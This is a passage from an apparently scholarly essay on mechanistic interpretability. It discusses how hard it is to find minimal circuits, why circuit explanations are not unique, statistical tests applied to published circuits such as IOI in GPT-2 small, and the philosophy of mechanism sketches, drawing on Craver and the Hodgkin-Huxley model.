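Finding a circuit that is no larger than a given size and sufficient for the network's output on a single input is an NP-complete problem. A proposed circuit is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder still (it is complete for a class called Σᵖ₂). Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because it may fail on just one of the possible inputs. These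 problems stay hard in shallow networks, and accepting a circuit of nearly the smallest size doesn't generally make them easy.

Quasi-minimal circuits are easier to find, at least for a single input. If a researcher removes the parts one at a time, in any order, some removal must break faithfulness, because the whole network is faithful and the empty circuit isn't. To find such a breaking point, the researcher can remove the first half of the parts, check whether the circuit is still faithful, and repeat the search within the half that must contain one. For 144 heads this takes about eight checks. The resulting circuit may still be large, since a faithful circuit of 143 heads is quasi-minimal even if only one of them is indispensable.

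Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit when its size doesn't matter. Their hardness results also concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that work well on the networks people train in practice, which may have structure that makes the search easier. But when a discovery method returns a small circuit without a proof that it is the smallest, it is sensible to assume that a smaller one may exist.

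### Counting the circuits that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) listed every faithful circuit in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They wanted to know whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the evidence determines a single value for it.

They trained small multilayer perceptrons to compute logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. For an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, they searched for every subnetwork, or circuit, that reproduced the gate without error. They then counted each circuit's valid interpretations, which are assignments of logical operations to neurons that match the neurons' behavior. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

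In repeats of the experiment, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. These are lower limits, because the repeats included only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network's components. A network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 circuits that fit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for places in the network whose activations match its steps. This did not produce a unique explanation either.

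The totals exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues counted all faithful circuits, including those with idle parts. If six idle connections can be added in any combination to a small working circuit, it and its variants count as 64 circuits. Some of the interpretations may also differ only in labelling. For example, a neuron that is highly active only when both inputs are true computes AND if high activity stands for "true", and NAND (the opposite of AND) if it stands for "false".

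But removing unnecessary parts can still leave more than one circuit. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits did not narrow the candidates to one. The two-branch network gives a reason to expect this, because its two smallest circuits are the same size.

The implications of these numbers for language models are less clear. A two-input gate has only four possible inputs, so some circuits will get all four answers right by luck. A circuit for IOI has to work across thousands of prompts, which should eliminate many accidental fits, but GPT-2 small also has vastly more subnetworks that could fit by accident. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can find several distinct circuits for one behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis. It calls this a Rashomon effect and suggests that it may be the greatest challenge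 in circuit discovery. Part of that variety comes from using different ablation methods, which amounts to asking different questions. Méloux and colleagues' result is more worrying because they held the question fixed.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The case for requiring uniqueness is easiest to see with two ways of computing XOR:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

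Both formulas give the right answer on all four inputs. Suppose one circuit in a network appears to follow the first formula, another appears to follow the second, and both circuits pass every test. If the network uses only one of them, the explanation based on the other is false. A researcher who found the false explanation would have the same test results to support it, so passing the tests would be no reason to believe it over its rival. The researcher may not even know a rival exists, since most people stop searching once they have a circuit that works.

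One response is to make the criteria stricter. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted only had to match the network's output, and Wang and colleagues' completeness test would presumably reject many of them. In the two-branch network, that test singles out the circuit with both branches, which a preference for small circuits can't do.

Even together, Wang and colleagues' three criteria don't guarantee a unique circuit. In the six-component network, {p} is faithful and minimal. It is also complete, because without p the other components sum to zero, just as the empty circuit does. But {p, q, r, s, t} also meets all three criteria, provided that x and y have different, nonzero averages. Chang and Bergen's stricter definition of completeness requires a circuit to include every component that matters under some ablation. If minimality excludes all other components, exactly one set qualifies,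 which here is {p, q, r, s, t}.

In a real network, almost every component probably has some slight effect under some ablation, so the unique circuit might include most of the network. Ignoring effects below a threshold, such as 1%, would keep it small, but the circuit would then depend on the threshold. A unique circuit can still have more than one interpretation. To choose between the two formulas for XOR, a researcher has to look at what individual neurons compute, for example by checking whether any neuron is active only when A and B are both true.

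Explanatory pluralists deny that there must be one right explanation. Their view is plausible when the explanations are compatible. In the two-branch network, each branch produces the answer, so a description of either one is true but incomplete. Circuits found with different replacement prompts can all be correct because they are answers to different questions. Pluralism is less helpful when two explanations contradict each other about the same neurons.

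It isn't always obvious which situation applies. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later put both accounts in one framework and found that they were each partly correct but couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed. This gives pluralists some support, because the conflict was smaller than it looked. But each account was also partly wrong, so readers who had accepted either one in full would have been misled.

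A more pragmatic reply is to judge explanations by whether they let us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that if two circuits do this equally well, it may not matter that there are two. This depends on which predictions count. The circuit {a, b} predicts the two-branch network's answer perfectly on every ordinary input, but wrongly implies that deleting a would change it. Anyone who wants to control the network therefore has a practical reason to reject {a, b}, so the pragmatic standard requires much the same knockout experiments as the stricter criteria. The two standards would differ only if rival explanations made the same predictions for every input and every intervention that anyone could try, and then it would be hard to say how the explanations differ in what they claim about the network.

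## How published circuits score on the three criteria

The IOI circuit's mixed results on the three criteria are easier to judge when compared with those of other circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies the same statistical tests to the IOI circuit and five other published circuits.

Two of the six circuits belong to compiled Tracr networks. One computes the proportion of "x" and the other reverses a sequence. Researchers discovered the other four circuits in trained networks. IOI and Greater-Than are in GPT-2 small, while Docstring and induction are in much smaller transformers. The induction task is to continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

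### Equivalence, independence and minimality

The null hypothesis of each of the three tests is that the circuit is ideal in some respect. A circuit passes unless the test produces strong evidence against that hypothesis.

The equivalence test is about faithfulness. On each prompt, either the circuit or the network scores higher, and if they are equally good at the task, each should win about half the time. The circuit passes unless there is strong evidence against

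|P(the circuit outscores the network) − ½| < 0.1

This test counts how often the circuit outscores the network and ignores by how much. The invented circuit that scored 2 and 3 on prompts where its network scored 4 and 1 would pass, because it outscores the network on one prompt out of two, although its score is far from the network's on both. A circuit that scored slightly below its network on every prompt would fail. So a failure shows that the circuit is consistently better or consistently worse than the network, but not that the difference is large.

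For the independence test, Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and run its complement. If the circuit contained everything relevant to the task, the complement's scores across prompts should be statistically independent of the whole network's scores. This is stricter than asking whether the complement fails at the task, because a complement that does very badly could still score slightly higher on the prompts where the whole network does well. But the test removes the whole circuit at once, so it can miss a backup, like b in the three-component network.

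The minimality test removes one edge of the circuit at a time and measures the average change in score. To set a baseline for that change, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove an edge from that path. They repeat this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than and 1,000 times for the other circuits. An edge counts as unnecessary if there is strong evidence that removing it changes the score by more than a random removal does in fewer than 90% of cases. Wang and colleagues' 1% threshold had no such baseline. However, because Shi and colleagues' test removes edges one at a time, it can reject edges that are part of a backup mechanism.

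| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(The caption to the published table gives the ticks and crosses the opposite meaning, but the text makes clear that a tick is a pass.)

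A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because a test with too few prompts may not detect a real defect. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often defective circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests. The compiled networks show that a correct circuit can pass, but they can't show that an incorrect one would fail.

The Docstring circuit passed the minimality test, but passing may require little. Shi and colleagues could still remove a small set of the circuit's edges without affecting faithfulness. The random edges they used for comparison had almost no effect in that network, so an edge of the circuit needed only a tiny effect to stand out.

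### How much of a circuit can go

Shi and colleagues also removed edges cumulatively, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little or no loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness score rose and fell as they removed edges, which they link to heads that work against the right answer.

Wang and colleagues' naive circuit has half the heads of their full circuit and a smaller faithfulness gap, but it is less complete. Some of the 20% of edges may likewise matter for completeness, as parts of backups that contribute little until something else fails. Shi and colleagues did not repeat the removals with other parts of the circuit knocked out, so their result doesn't show which edges belong to backups and which never matter. For Greater-Than, where half the circuit can be removed, it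 seems more likely that the published circuit is too big.

Even so, the discovered circuits are not arbitrary. Shi and colleagues compared each one with random circuits of various sizes. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the whole network, presumably because a random circuit of that size still tends to lack a few edges required for the task. The Docstring and induction circuits outperformed random circuits 30% the size of their networks.

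Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from its complement. But on IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit also moved the network's performance further from normal than removing every edge did. This happened when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not under zero ablation. Since removing part of the network can do more damage than removing all of it, the damage can't measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains. Shi and colleagues conclude that the effect of knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, which raises doubts about later work that uses this effect as its only measure of completeness.

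### Circuits made of features

The largest network in that comparison was GPT-2 small. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for circuits in Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, and in the much larger Gemma-2-2b. The parts of their circuits were features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a large set.

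Hanna and Mueller studied how a language model handles unfinished sentences with two readings. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can end with a full stop or continue with "was". They kept the features with the largest estimated effects on the choice between the two continuations, then calculated the faithfulness ratio, which is ideally 1.

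| Model | Sentence type | Features | Faithfulness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "… signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "… knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "… signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "… knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

These ratios are poor even though the evaluation favored the circuits in two ways. Hanna and Mueller kept every feature in the earliest layers when they calculated the ratio, including those outside the circuit, because early-layer features mostly detect individual words. They also evaluated the circuits on the same sentences they had used to find them, 24 of each type.

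They think the 3.48 probably reflects missing features that favour the comma. The calculation may also contribute, because it averages the ratios of individual prompts and so can be skewed by the outliers that Wu and colleagues described. As they added more features, the value approached 1 slowly and unsteadily. It came close to 1 only with many hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and more than a thousand in Gemma-2-2b, too many for them to label by hand.

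The labelled features nevertheless had the effects their labels suggested. For the first sentence type, Hanna and Mueller switched on features in Pythia-70m that detect subjects, switched off those that detect objects, and adjusted those that detect the end of a clause. This made "was" more likely than the comma, reversing the original order. Changing the same number of random features did not have this effect. The result held on a benchmark of almost 16,000 sentences of the two types. In Gemma-2-2b, the intervention on "knew the song" sentences was less convincing. It raised the probability of a full stop to only 0.4% while reducing that of "was" to about one in a billion, so some other word was probably more likely than either.

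Features that can reverse a preference are clearly part of how the model forms it. But in the same model, the circuit for "knew the song" reproduces only a fifth of the preference. Hanna and Mueller accept that they have not described the full mechanism. They argue that the strongest features are enough to answer their questions, such as whether the model represents both readings at once. They found features for both readings active on the same sentence.

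### Circuits made of populations

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* is a larger and more detailed study. It mainly examines Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters and 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label.

According to the paper, some heads store the class of each example sentence at its label. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them. "Brake" heads make the model less likely to output whichever label came last, which corrects a bias towards recent examples.

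The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7. To test faithfulness, the researchers kept a set of named heads and replaced the output of every other head with its output on another prompt. They did this only at the final position and let earlier positions run normally, so the test covers how the model uses the stored classes but not how it stores them. Other experiments in the paper cover storage. The margins below are derived from the paper's figures for two kinds of label.

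| Heads kept at the final position | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All (the intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| A random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The paper reports that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The figures in its table work out to 49% and 59%, or 60% and 77% with mean ablation. Either way, the named heads keep far more of the margin than a random set of similar size.

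The set grew to 189 heads when the researchers studied labels that are meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", and found more heads that mattered for them. With these heads, the circuit's margin is more than twice the intact model's. This overshoot makes the circuit score badly on Wang and colleagues' measure. Its gap from the model is 0.89 nats for the first kind of label and 1.26 for the second, larger than the gaps of 0.69 and 0.95 from keeping no heads at all.

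The paper nevertheless calls the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in those layers doesn't lower the margin. Removing them raises it, since most of them reduce the margin. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to find everything that helps the model choose the right label. It doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' definition, because the circuit and the network already differ before any knockout. An explanation of the model's actual margin has to include the omitted heads that reduce it.

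### A change of reference value

The choice of replacement value nearly led to a wrong conclusion about the in-context learning circuit. With averages over ordinary text as the replacement values, the original 67 named heads got a margin of −0.88 on labels such as "foo", a random set of the same size got −0.79, and an empty set got −0.81. The test therefore could not distinguish the circuit from an arbitrary collection of heads. According to the paper, these averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over similar prompts were, and replacing about a thousand heads with them put the later layers in a state they had never been in.

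Averaging over similar prompts solved this problem, but another remained. The researchers at first resampled from the next prompt in the list. Because the dataset repeated each prompt with different pairs of labels, the next prompt on this task had the same sentences in the same arrangement, so the heads outside the circuit kept supplying information that helped with the answer. On labels such as "foo", this made the circuit's 79 heads appear to exceed the intact model by 0.49 nats, whereas they fell 0.28 nats short of it with a properly matched replacement.

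Such an error is hard to notice because it produces a good score. It also makes published scores hard to compare, since few papers describe errors in their earlier versions. In Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, for instance, the two replacements could have led to opposite conclusions about whether the circuit or the model does better.

### Many heads with small effects

The same paper acknowledges that its circuit is not minimal in the usual sense, because no single reader or brake is necessary. In Qwen3-4B, removing the most important single head lowers the margin by only 0.14 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowers it by 0.74, whereas removing 20 random heads raises it slightly. Removing 24 brakes raises it by 1.39.

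Most of the circuit would therefore fail the leave-one-out test. It might pass Wang and colleagues' more permissive test, but the researchers did not run that test. They argue instead that the model has to use many heads, because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the preference for the right label, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

This argument gives a lower limit of seven, far below 189. It shows that a population of heads is needed, but not that every head in this one contributes. Another experiment gives some evidence that the heads do different work. The researchers removed seventeen of the twenty main readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on one set of labels. They then multiplied the output of the remaining three by four. This recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying by eight made the result worse. If the seventeen heads had only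 strengthened the same signal, amplifying the other three should have made up for their removal.

The paper therefore describes each population by the direction in the vector space that its heads read or write, and compares that direction with random ones. This changes the unit of explanation from the head to the population. The joint removals suggest that the readers and the brakes both matter, but they don't show whether each head in a population is necessary.

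### Whether small circuits need small networks

These cases suggest that small circuits pass the tests only in small or artificial networks. The only circuits to pass all of Shi and colleagues' tests were compiled, and the two from toy transformers did better than the two from GPT-2 small. Gemma-2-2b needed more features than Pythia-70m. One or two reader heads were enough in a 3.4-million-parameter model that the in-context learning researchers trained on a synthetic version of their task. In the Qwen3 family, the effect of removing the most important reader fell from 22% of the margin in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 15% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

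Induction appears in both kinds of network. Of the discovered circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests, the one for induction in a toy transformer did best. In GPT-2 small, *MechRL* describes the faithful circuit as diffuse. The paper ranked the network's roughly 32,000 edges by estimated importance, and a faithful circuit was possible only when about the top 16,000 were available. That number may overstate the circuit's size, because the importance estimates are unreliable. On IOI, a circuit chosen by a similar ranking needed 1,000 edges to be as faithful as one with 211 edges that ACDC found by testing edges directly.

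ACDC also provides the best evidence against the pattern. *MechRL* ran it on ten behaviours of GPT-2 small, which is an ordinary trained network, and required a faithfulness of at least 0.9, where 1 means that the circuit and the network give identical probabilities and 0 corresponds to cutting every edge. On nine of the ten, ACDC succeeded with between 67 and 502 edges:

| Behaviour | Edges | Faithfulness |
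|---|---|---|
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 0.94 |
| Greater-Than | 84 | 0.94 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 0.91 |
| IOI | 211 | 0.90 |
| Docstring | 502 | 0.94 |
| Naming a country's capital | 113 | 0.72 |

The largest successful circuit has less than 2% of the network's edges. These scores use only twenty pairs of prompts per behaviour, and Geng and colleagues showed that such scores can favour the wrong circuit. They also don't measure completeness. But they do show that a small circuit in an ordinary network can closely match the network's output on the test prompts. The failures with capitals and induction suggest that whether such a circuit exists depends on the behaviour as well as the network. GPT-2 small seems to use only a few of its parts for some tasks and almost all of them for others.

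Some of the failures may also come from the particular circuit tested. If half of the edges in the published Greater-Than circuit can be removed, a better circuit for the same behaviour exists, and we learn little about GPT-2 small from the failure on minimality. Model size alone can't explain the failures, because both circuits from toy transformers failed the equivalence test. The two compiled networks differ from the others in that researchers knew the right circuit before testing it.

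Training can also produce small circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains sparsely connected networks, in which a behaviour has far fewer ways to spread out. A small circuit in such a network is good evidence about what training can produce, but not evidence that Qwen3-4B, which was trained in the ordinary way, contains a small circuit for the same task.

The most direct counterexample would be a small circuit from an ordinary model of a few billion parameters whose output stayed close to the model's on single prompts, both before and after the same parts were knocked out of each. ACDC's circuits for GPT-2 small would be an easy place to start, since *MechRL* did not test them this way.

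Holding the task and the search method fixed while varying only the size of the model would also help. The in-context learning paper comes closest with its four Qwen3 models. It found 70 readers among the 288 heads it examined in the smallest model (24%) and 103 among 640 in the largest (16%). Whether circuits become less compact as models grow therefore depends partly on whether one counts heads or compares that count with the size of the network. These counts come from removing heads one at a time, which can miss backups, and the paper did not look for the smallest faithful circuit at each size.

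## Mechanism sketches and complete mechanistic models

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality are criteria for which heads or edges belong to a circuit, not for what those parts do. Philosophers of science call a description a mechanism sketch if it names the right parts but leaves gaps in the account of how they work. Their main example is the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the action potential, one of the most successful models in biology.

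### Sketches, schemata and complete descriptions

Machamer, Darden and Craver distinguish two kinds of incomplete description. A mechanism schema is an abstract description that someone can fill in with known parts and activities, while a mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can fill yet. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema for how cells make proteins. It leaves out nearly all the detail, but a biologist can replace each arrow with a full chemical account. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram had more detail, showing where the energy comes from and where in the cell the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) join up. It was still a sketch because it had no step that put the amino acids in the right order.

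Even a full description of a mechanism has to stop at some level. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions "bottom out" in parts and activities that a field considers unproblematic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds, without explaining them through quantum physics. Circuit researchers presumably stop at adding and multiplying vectors and matrices, since they aren't expected to explain how a computer multiplies.

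In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver arranges descriptions along a scale. The scale starts with phenomenal models, which describe a system's inputs and outputs but nothing in between. It continues through sketches and increasingly detailed schemata to the ideally complete description, which includes every part, property, activity and feature of organisation relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thinks few models, if any, are ideally complete, and that such a model would contain too much for anyone to learn from. A more realistic standard is pragmatic completeness, which means including enough to satisfy whoever asked for the explanation.

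Gaps in a mechanism sketch are easier to notice when a diagram marks them with a question mark or an empty box than when a word stands in for the missing part. Craver calls such words filler terms, and his examples include "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent". A filler term is harmless if people treat it as a placeholder, or if they can replace it with a known mechanism, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. But if people forget that the mechanism behind the word is unknown, they have only an illusion of understanding.

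### How-possibly and how-actually models

A description with no obvious gaps can also be wrong. In 1954 James Watson proposed that cells use holes in RNA to put amino acids in order. In his account, the surrounding bases determine the shape of each hole, each amino acid falls into the hole it fits, and neighbouring amino acids then bond. This supplied the step missing from Zamecnik's diagram. But biologists later found that most of the RNA in cells was very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly, so holes in that RNA could hardly account for the differences between their proteins.

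Craver therefore uses a separate scale for how well a model matches the actual mechanism. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, even if nobody knows whether the parts exist. A how-actually model describes the real ones. How-plausibly models lie in between and fit what is known about the system to varying degrees. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but they are only a how-possibly model of human multiplication because most people don't multiply that way. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2020) mentions critics who make a similar complaint about theories of grammar, which build sentences by a series of formal operations that are often hard to detect in speakers' minds.

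### The Hodgkin-Huxley equations

When a nerve cell fires, the voltage across its membrane rises from about −65 millivolts to about +35 and then falls again. This pulse is called an action potential, and it happens because the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current I across the membrane of a giant nerve fibre in the squid:

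I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leakage of other ions. V is the membrane's voltage relative to its resting level, and each G is a maximum conductance, or how easily that type of ion can cross when the membrane is fully open to it. V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which the corresponding ions have no net flow. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time and set the share of the maximum conductance available at any moment. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.8, then m³h is 0.1, so the sodium conductance is a tenth of its maximum.

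From this equation, Hodgkin and Huxley derived the size, shape and speed of the action potential, the threshold for triggering it, and the short period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite. But they denied having explained why the conductances change. They had chosen the equations for n, m and h to fit their recordings, and wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind.

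That mechanism involved particles inside the membrane. Three of them had to move into position before sodium could pass, and a fourth could block the way. If m is the probability that any one of the three has moved, and h is the probability that the fourth isn't blocking, then m³h is the probability that sodium can get through. This interpretation fits the equation, but Hodgkin and Huxley said they could have used one variable for sodium and chose two because that made the curves easier to fit. A different choice would have suggested different particles, or none. They had already given up an earlier idea because it didn't fit some of their results, and Hodgkin later recalled that electrical recordings alone could reveal only the general type of mechanism.

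Craver agrees with their modest assessment. He counts the equations for n, m and h as phenomenal, and the particles as a how-possibly sketch at best. But he thinks Hodgkin and Huxley's background knowledge partly explains the action potential. They knew that the membrane's permeability changes and that the resulting flow of ions is the current. This sketch accounts for the shape of the pulse in terms of changing currents but does not explain the changes in conductance.

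In the following decade, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through gated protein pores, which they called channels. At first, many scientists treated "channel" as a filler term. Hille recalled that at annual meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists asked anyone who used the word to say that it implied nothing about a mechanism. Their doubts became harder to maintain as biochemists isolated and sequenced the proteins, and others recorded from single channels, altered them genetically and blocked them with drugs. Craver counts this agreement between independent methods as one mark of a real part.

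The later account supplies the missing steps. A change in voltage pushes on positive charges spaced along a helix in the sodium channel. The helix rotates, the pore opens and sodium enters the cell. A ball on the end of a protein chain then plugs the pore. The account also explains the gating charge, a very slight movement of charge as the channel opens, which equals the charge carried by the turning helix. The gating charge apparently does nothing for the cell's signals, but it helps to distinguish this mechanism from others that would produce the same pulse.

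Craver argues that knowing a mechanism is useful for more than predicting action potentials, because it also helps us predict when a regularity will break down and work out how to change it. For example, anyone who knows about the ball and chain can predict that cutting the chain will stop the channel from closing in the usual way, an experiment that the symbol h would not have suggested.

He concedes that some features of the equations turned out to correspond to features of the channels, though imperfectly and, in his view, by luck. A good fit can therefore point towards the right mechanism. Hodgkin and Huxley were still right to be cautious, because in 1952 they couldn't tell which features of the equations corresponded to something real.

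### Whether a model must map onto parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this verdict into a general requirement. A model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables plausibly correspond to causal relations among them. In the 1952 equation, the sodium current meets this requirement, but m and h did not, as far as anyone knew at the time.

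Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, stress that a model has to include some details of the mechanism, but not all of them.

The main objection is that many good explanations seem to fail even this test. Michael Rescorla, one of the critics whom Siegel and Craver answer, uses the example of the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without mentioning molecules. The law helps to explain why a balloon pops when a girl heats it with a hair dryer. Siegel and Craver agree, but they point out that this explains an event by its cause, while the mapping requirement applies to constitutive explanations, which describe how a system's parts make it behave as it does. The law only restates more precisely the fact that gases expand when heated, without explaining why they do. Siegel and Craver compare this to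 explaining a sleeping pill's effect by its "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep.

This reply works less well against Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2014), which analyses a mathematical model that, in Ross's view, is explanatory but doesn't fit the mechanists' framework. Ross draws on Robert Batterman's idea of a minimal model, which, roughly, explains why many different systems behave alike by showing that the differences between them don't matter. Mapping such a model onto the parts of one system would miss its purpose. For IOI, the objection has little force when the question is how GPT-2 small does the task, but it would have more if someone asked why many separately trained networks all come to do it.

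### Functional analyses as sketches

Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, without saying what carries them out. Philosophers call this functional analysis. The three-step procedure for IOI is an example, since it leaves out the attention heads that carry out the steps. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are mechanism sketches, because they leave out some of the structure that a full mechanistic explanation would describe.

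Critics object that this treats a deliberate omission as a defect. The same computation can run on chips, neurons or paper, so a description of it doesn't seem incomplete when it leaves out the material. Egan, in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and Neural Mechanisms*, describes a common type of explanation in cognitive neuroscience. A theorist proposes that a system computes a certain mathematical function, then explains how computing it amounts to exercising the ability being explained in the system's normal environment. If such explanations are adequate as they stand, it is a mistake to call them sketches.

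Craver accepts that some good explanations ignore low-level detail. His other complaint about functional analysis is that a sequence of steps that would produce the behaviour may not be the one that does. This complaint applies to IOI whether or not an explanation needs low-level detail. Excluding the repeated name and excluding the subject of the last clause (rules A and B earlier) give the same answers on ordinary prompts, so each rule is a how-possibly model until someone looks inside the network.

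Rabiza applies Piccinini and Craver's idea of mechanism sketches to neural networks. On a strict view, a mechanistic explanation must list all the relevant parts and operations, without placeholders. A neural network is a mathematical specification, and the computer that runs it usually has no physical part corresponding to each artificial neuron. Rabiza concludes that functional analyses of networks can count as mechanism sketches that deliberately leave out the hardware. He thinks such sketches are usually good enough, except where physical details such as processing speed affect the result. By his account, Kästner and Crook also want researchers to focus on how complex AI systems are organised functionally. Williams and colleagues add that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic, because an activity treated as simple at one level may have its own mechanism at the level below.

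The IOI circuit is also a sketch, but for a different reason from the one Rabiza gives for his examples, which come from other networks. Its important gaps are in the account of the computation, so a full description of the computer chip would not fill them.

### The gaps in the IOI circuit

Hodgkin and Huxley could not inspect the molecules in the membrane, but researchers can read every weight in GPT-2 small and record every activation. Researchers have therefore had a complete low-level description of the model's mechanism from the start, though it is as unhelpful to a human reader as Craver would expect. They lack an account of what the parts contribute to the task, in terms people can follow.

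Wang and colleagues are open about where their account falls short.

- They left the MLPs and the normalisation steps intact in their main experiments, and they don't know what either contributes. In early tests, the network stayed good at the task when they knocked out any one MLP other than the first. Since it fails without all of those together, the later MLPs must do something essential between them.
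- They don't understand the attention of the S-Inhibition Heads. At the end of the prompt, these heads give about half of their attention to the second "John", but the paper doesn't explain what makes them look there.
- They didn't examine the weights of the Duplicate Token Heads to see whether these heads really compare tokens for a match and copy the position of the earlier one. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on where the heads attend and what happens when their output changes.
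- They left out a similar analysis of the Induction Heads' weights. In earlier research, heads of this type predicted that whatever followed a token last time would follow it again. In the IOI circuit they help to locate the first "John", which is a different job.

These gaps make the circuit a sketch by Machamer and colleagues' definition, since some of its stages are still missing pieces. A better score on the three criteria wouldn't change this. Craver recommends knocking out a part and observing the effect as one way to show that the part is relevant. But he also expects an explanation to describe the parts' activities and how the parts are organised, and knockout experiments alone establish much less about these.

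The mapping requirement leads to a similar result. A bare list of heads and edges satisfies the part about components, because every head on it is real. But an edge shows only that one head's output affects another head, not what information passes between them. The three-step procedure specifies the information but not where the network computes it. Wang and colleagues connect the two through the names they give the heads, so the mapping depends largely on whether those names describe what the heads compute.

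### Whether "Name Mover" is a placeholder

A sceptic might compare "Name Mover" with "dormitive virtue". If researchers had called a head a Name Mover only because removing it made the answer "Mary" less likely, the label would merely repeat that result.

Wang and colleagues explain "move" in terms of two operations that every attention head performs, attending and writing. At the end of the prompt, the Name Movers give an average of 59% of their attention to "Mary". The more attention they give to a name, the more their output favours that name (correlation above 0.81). A separate test of their weights, described earlier, shows that they copy names in general. These operations can be substituted for the label "Name Mover", so it is no more a placeholder than "coding" is in genetics.

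"S-Inhibition" deserves more suspicion because "inhibit" is on Craver's list of filler terms, though here the label is partly filled in. When Wang and colleagues replaced what these heads send to the Name Movers with signals from three-name prompts, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the word describes a measured effect. They also found that the heads send two signals, one carrying the repeated name itself and the other carrying the position where it first occurred. Position has the larger effect, and together the two signals account for the whole average difference in attention between "Mary" and the first "John". But the label does not describe how the heads come to attend to the right place.

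The label "Backup Name Mover" comes closest to being a placeholder because it covers several activities. The eight heads with this label differ in which names they attend to and copy in the intact network.

### Testing what the parts do

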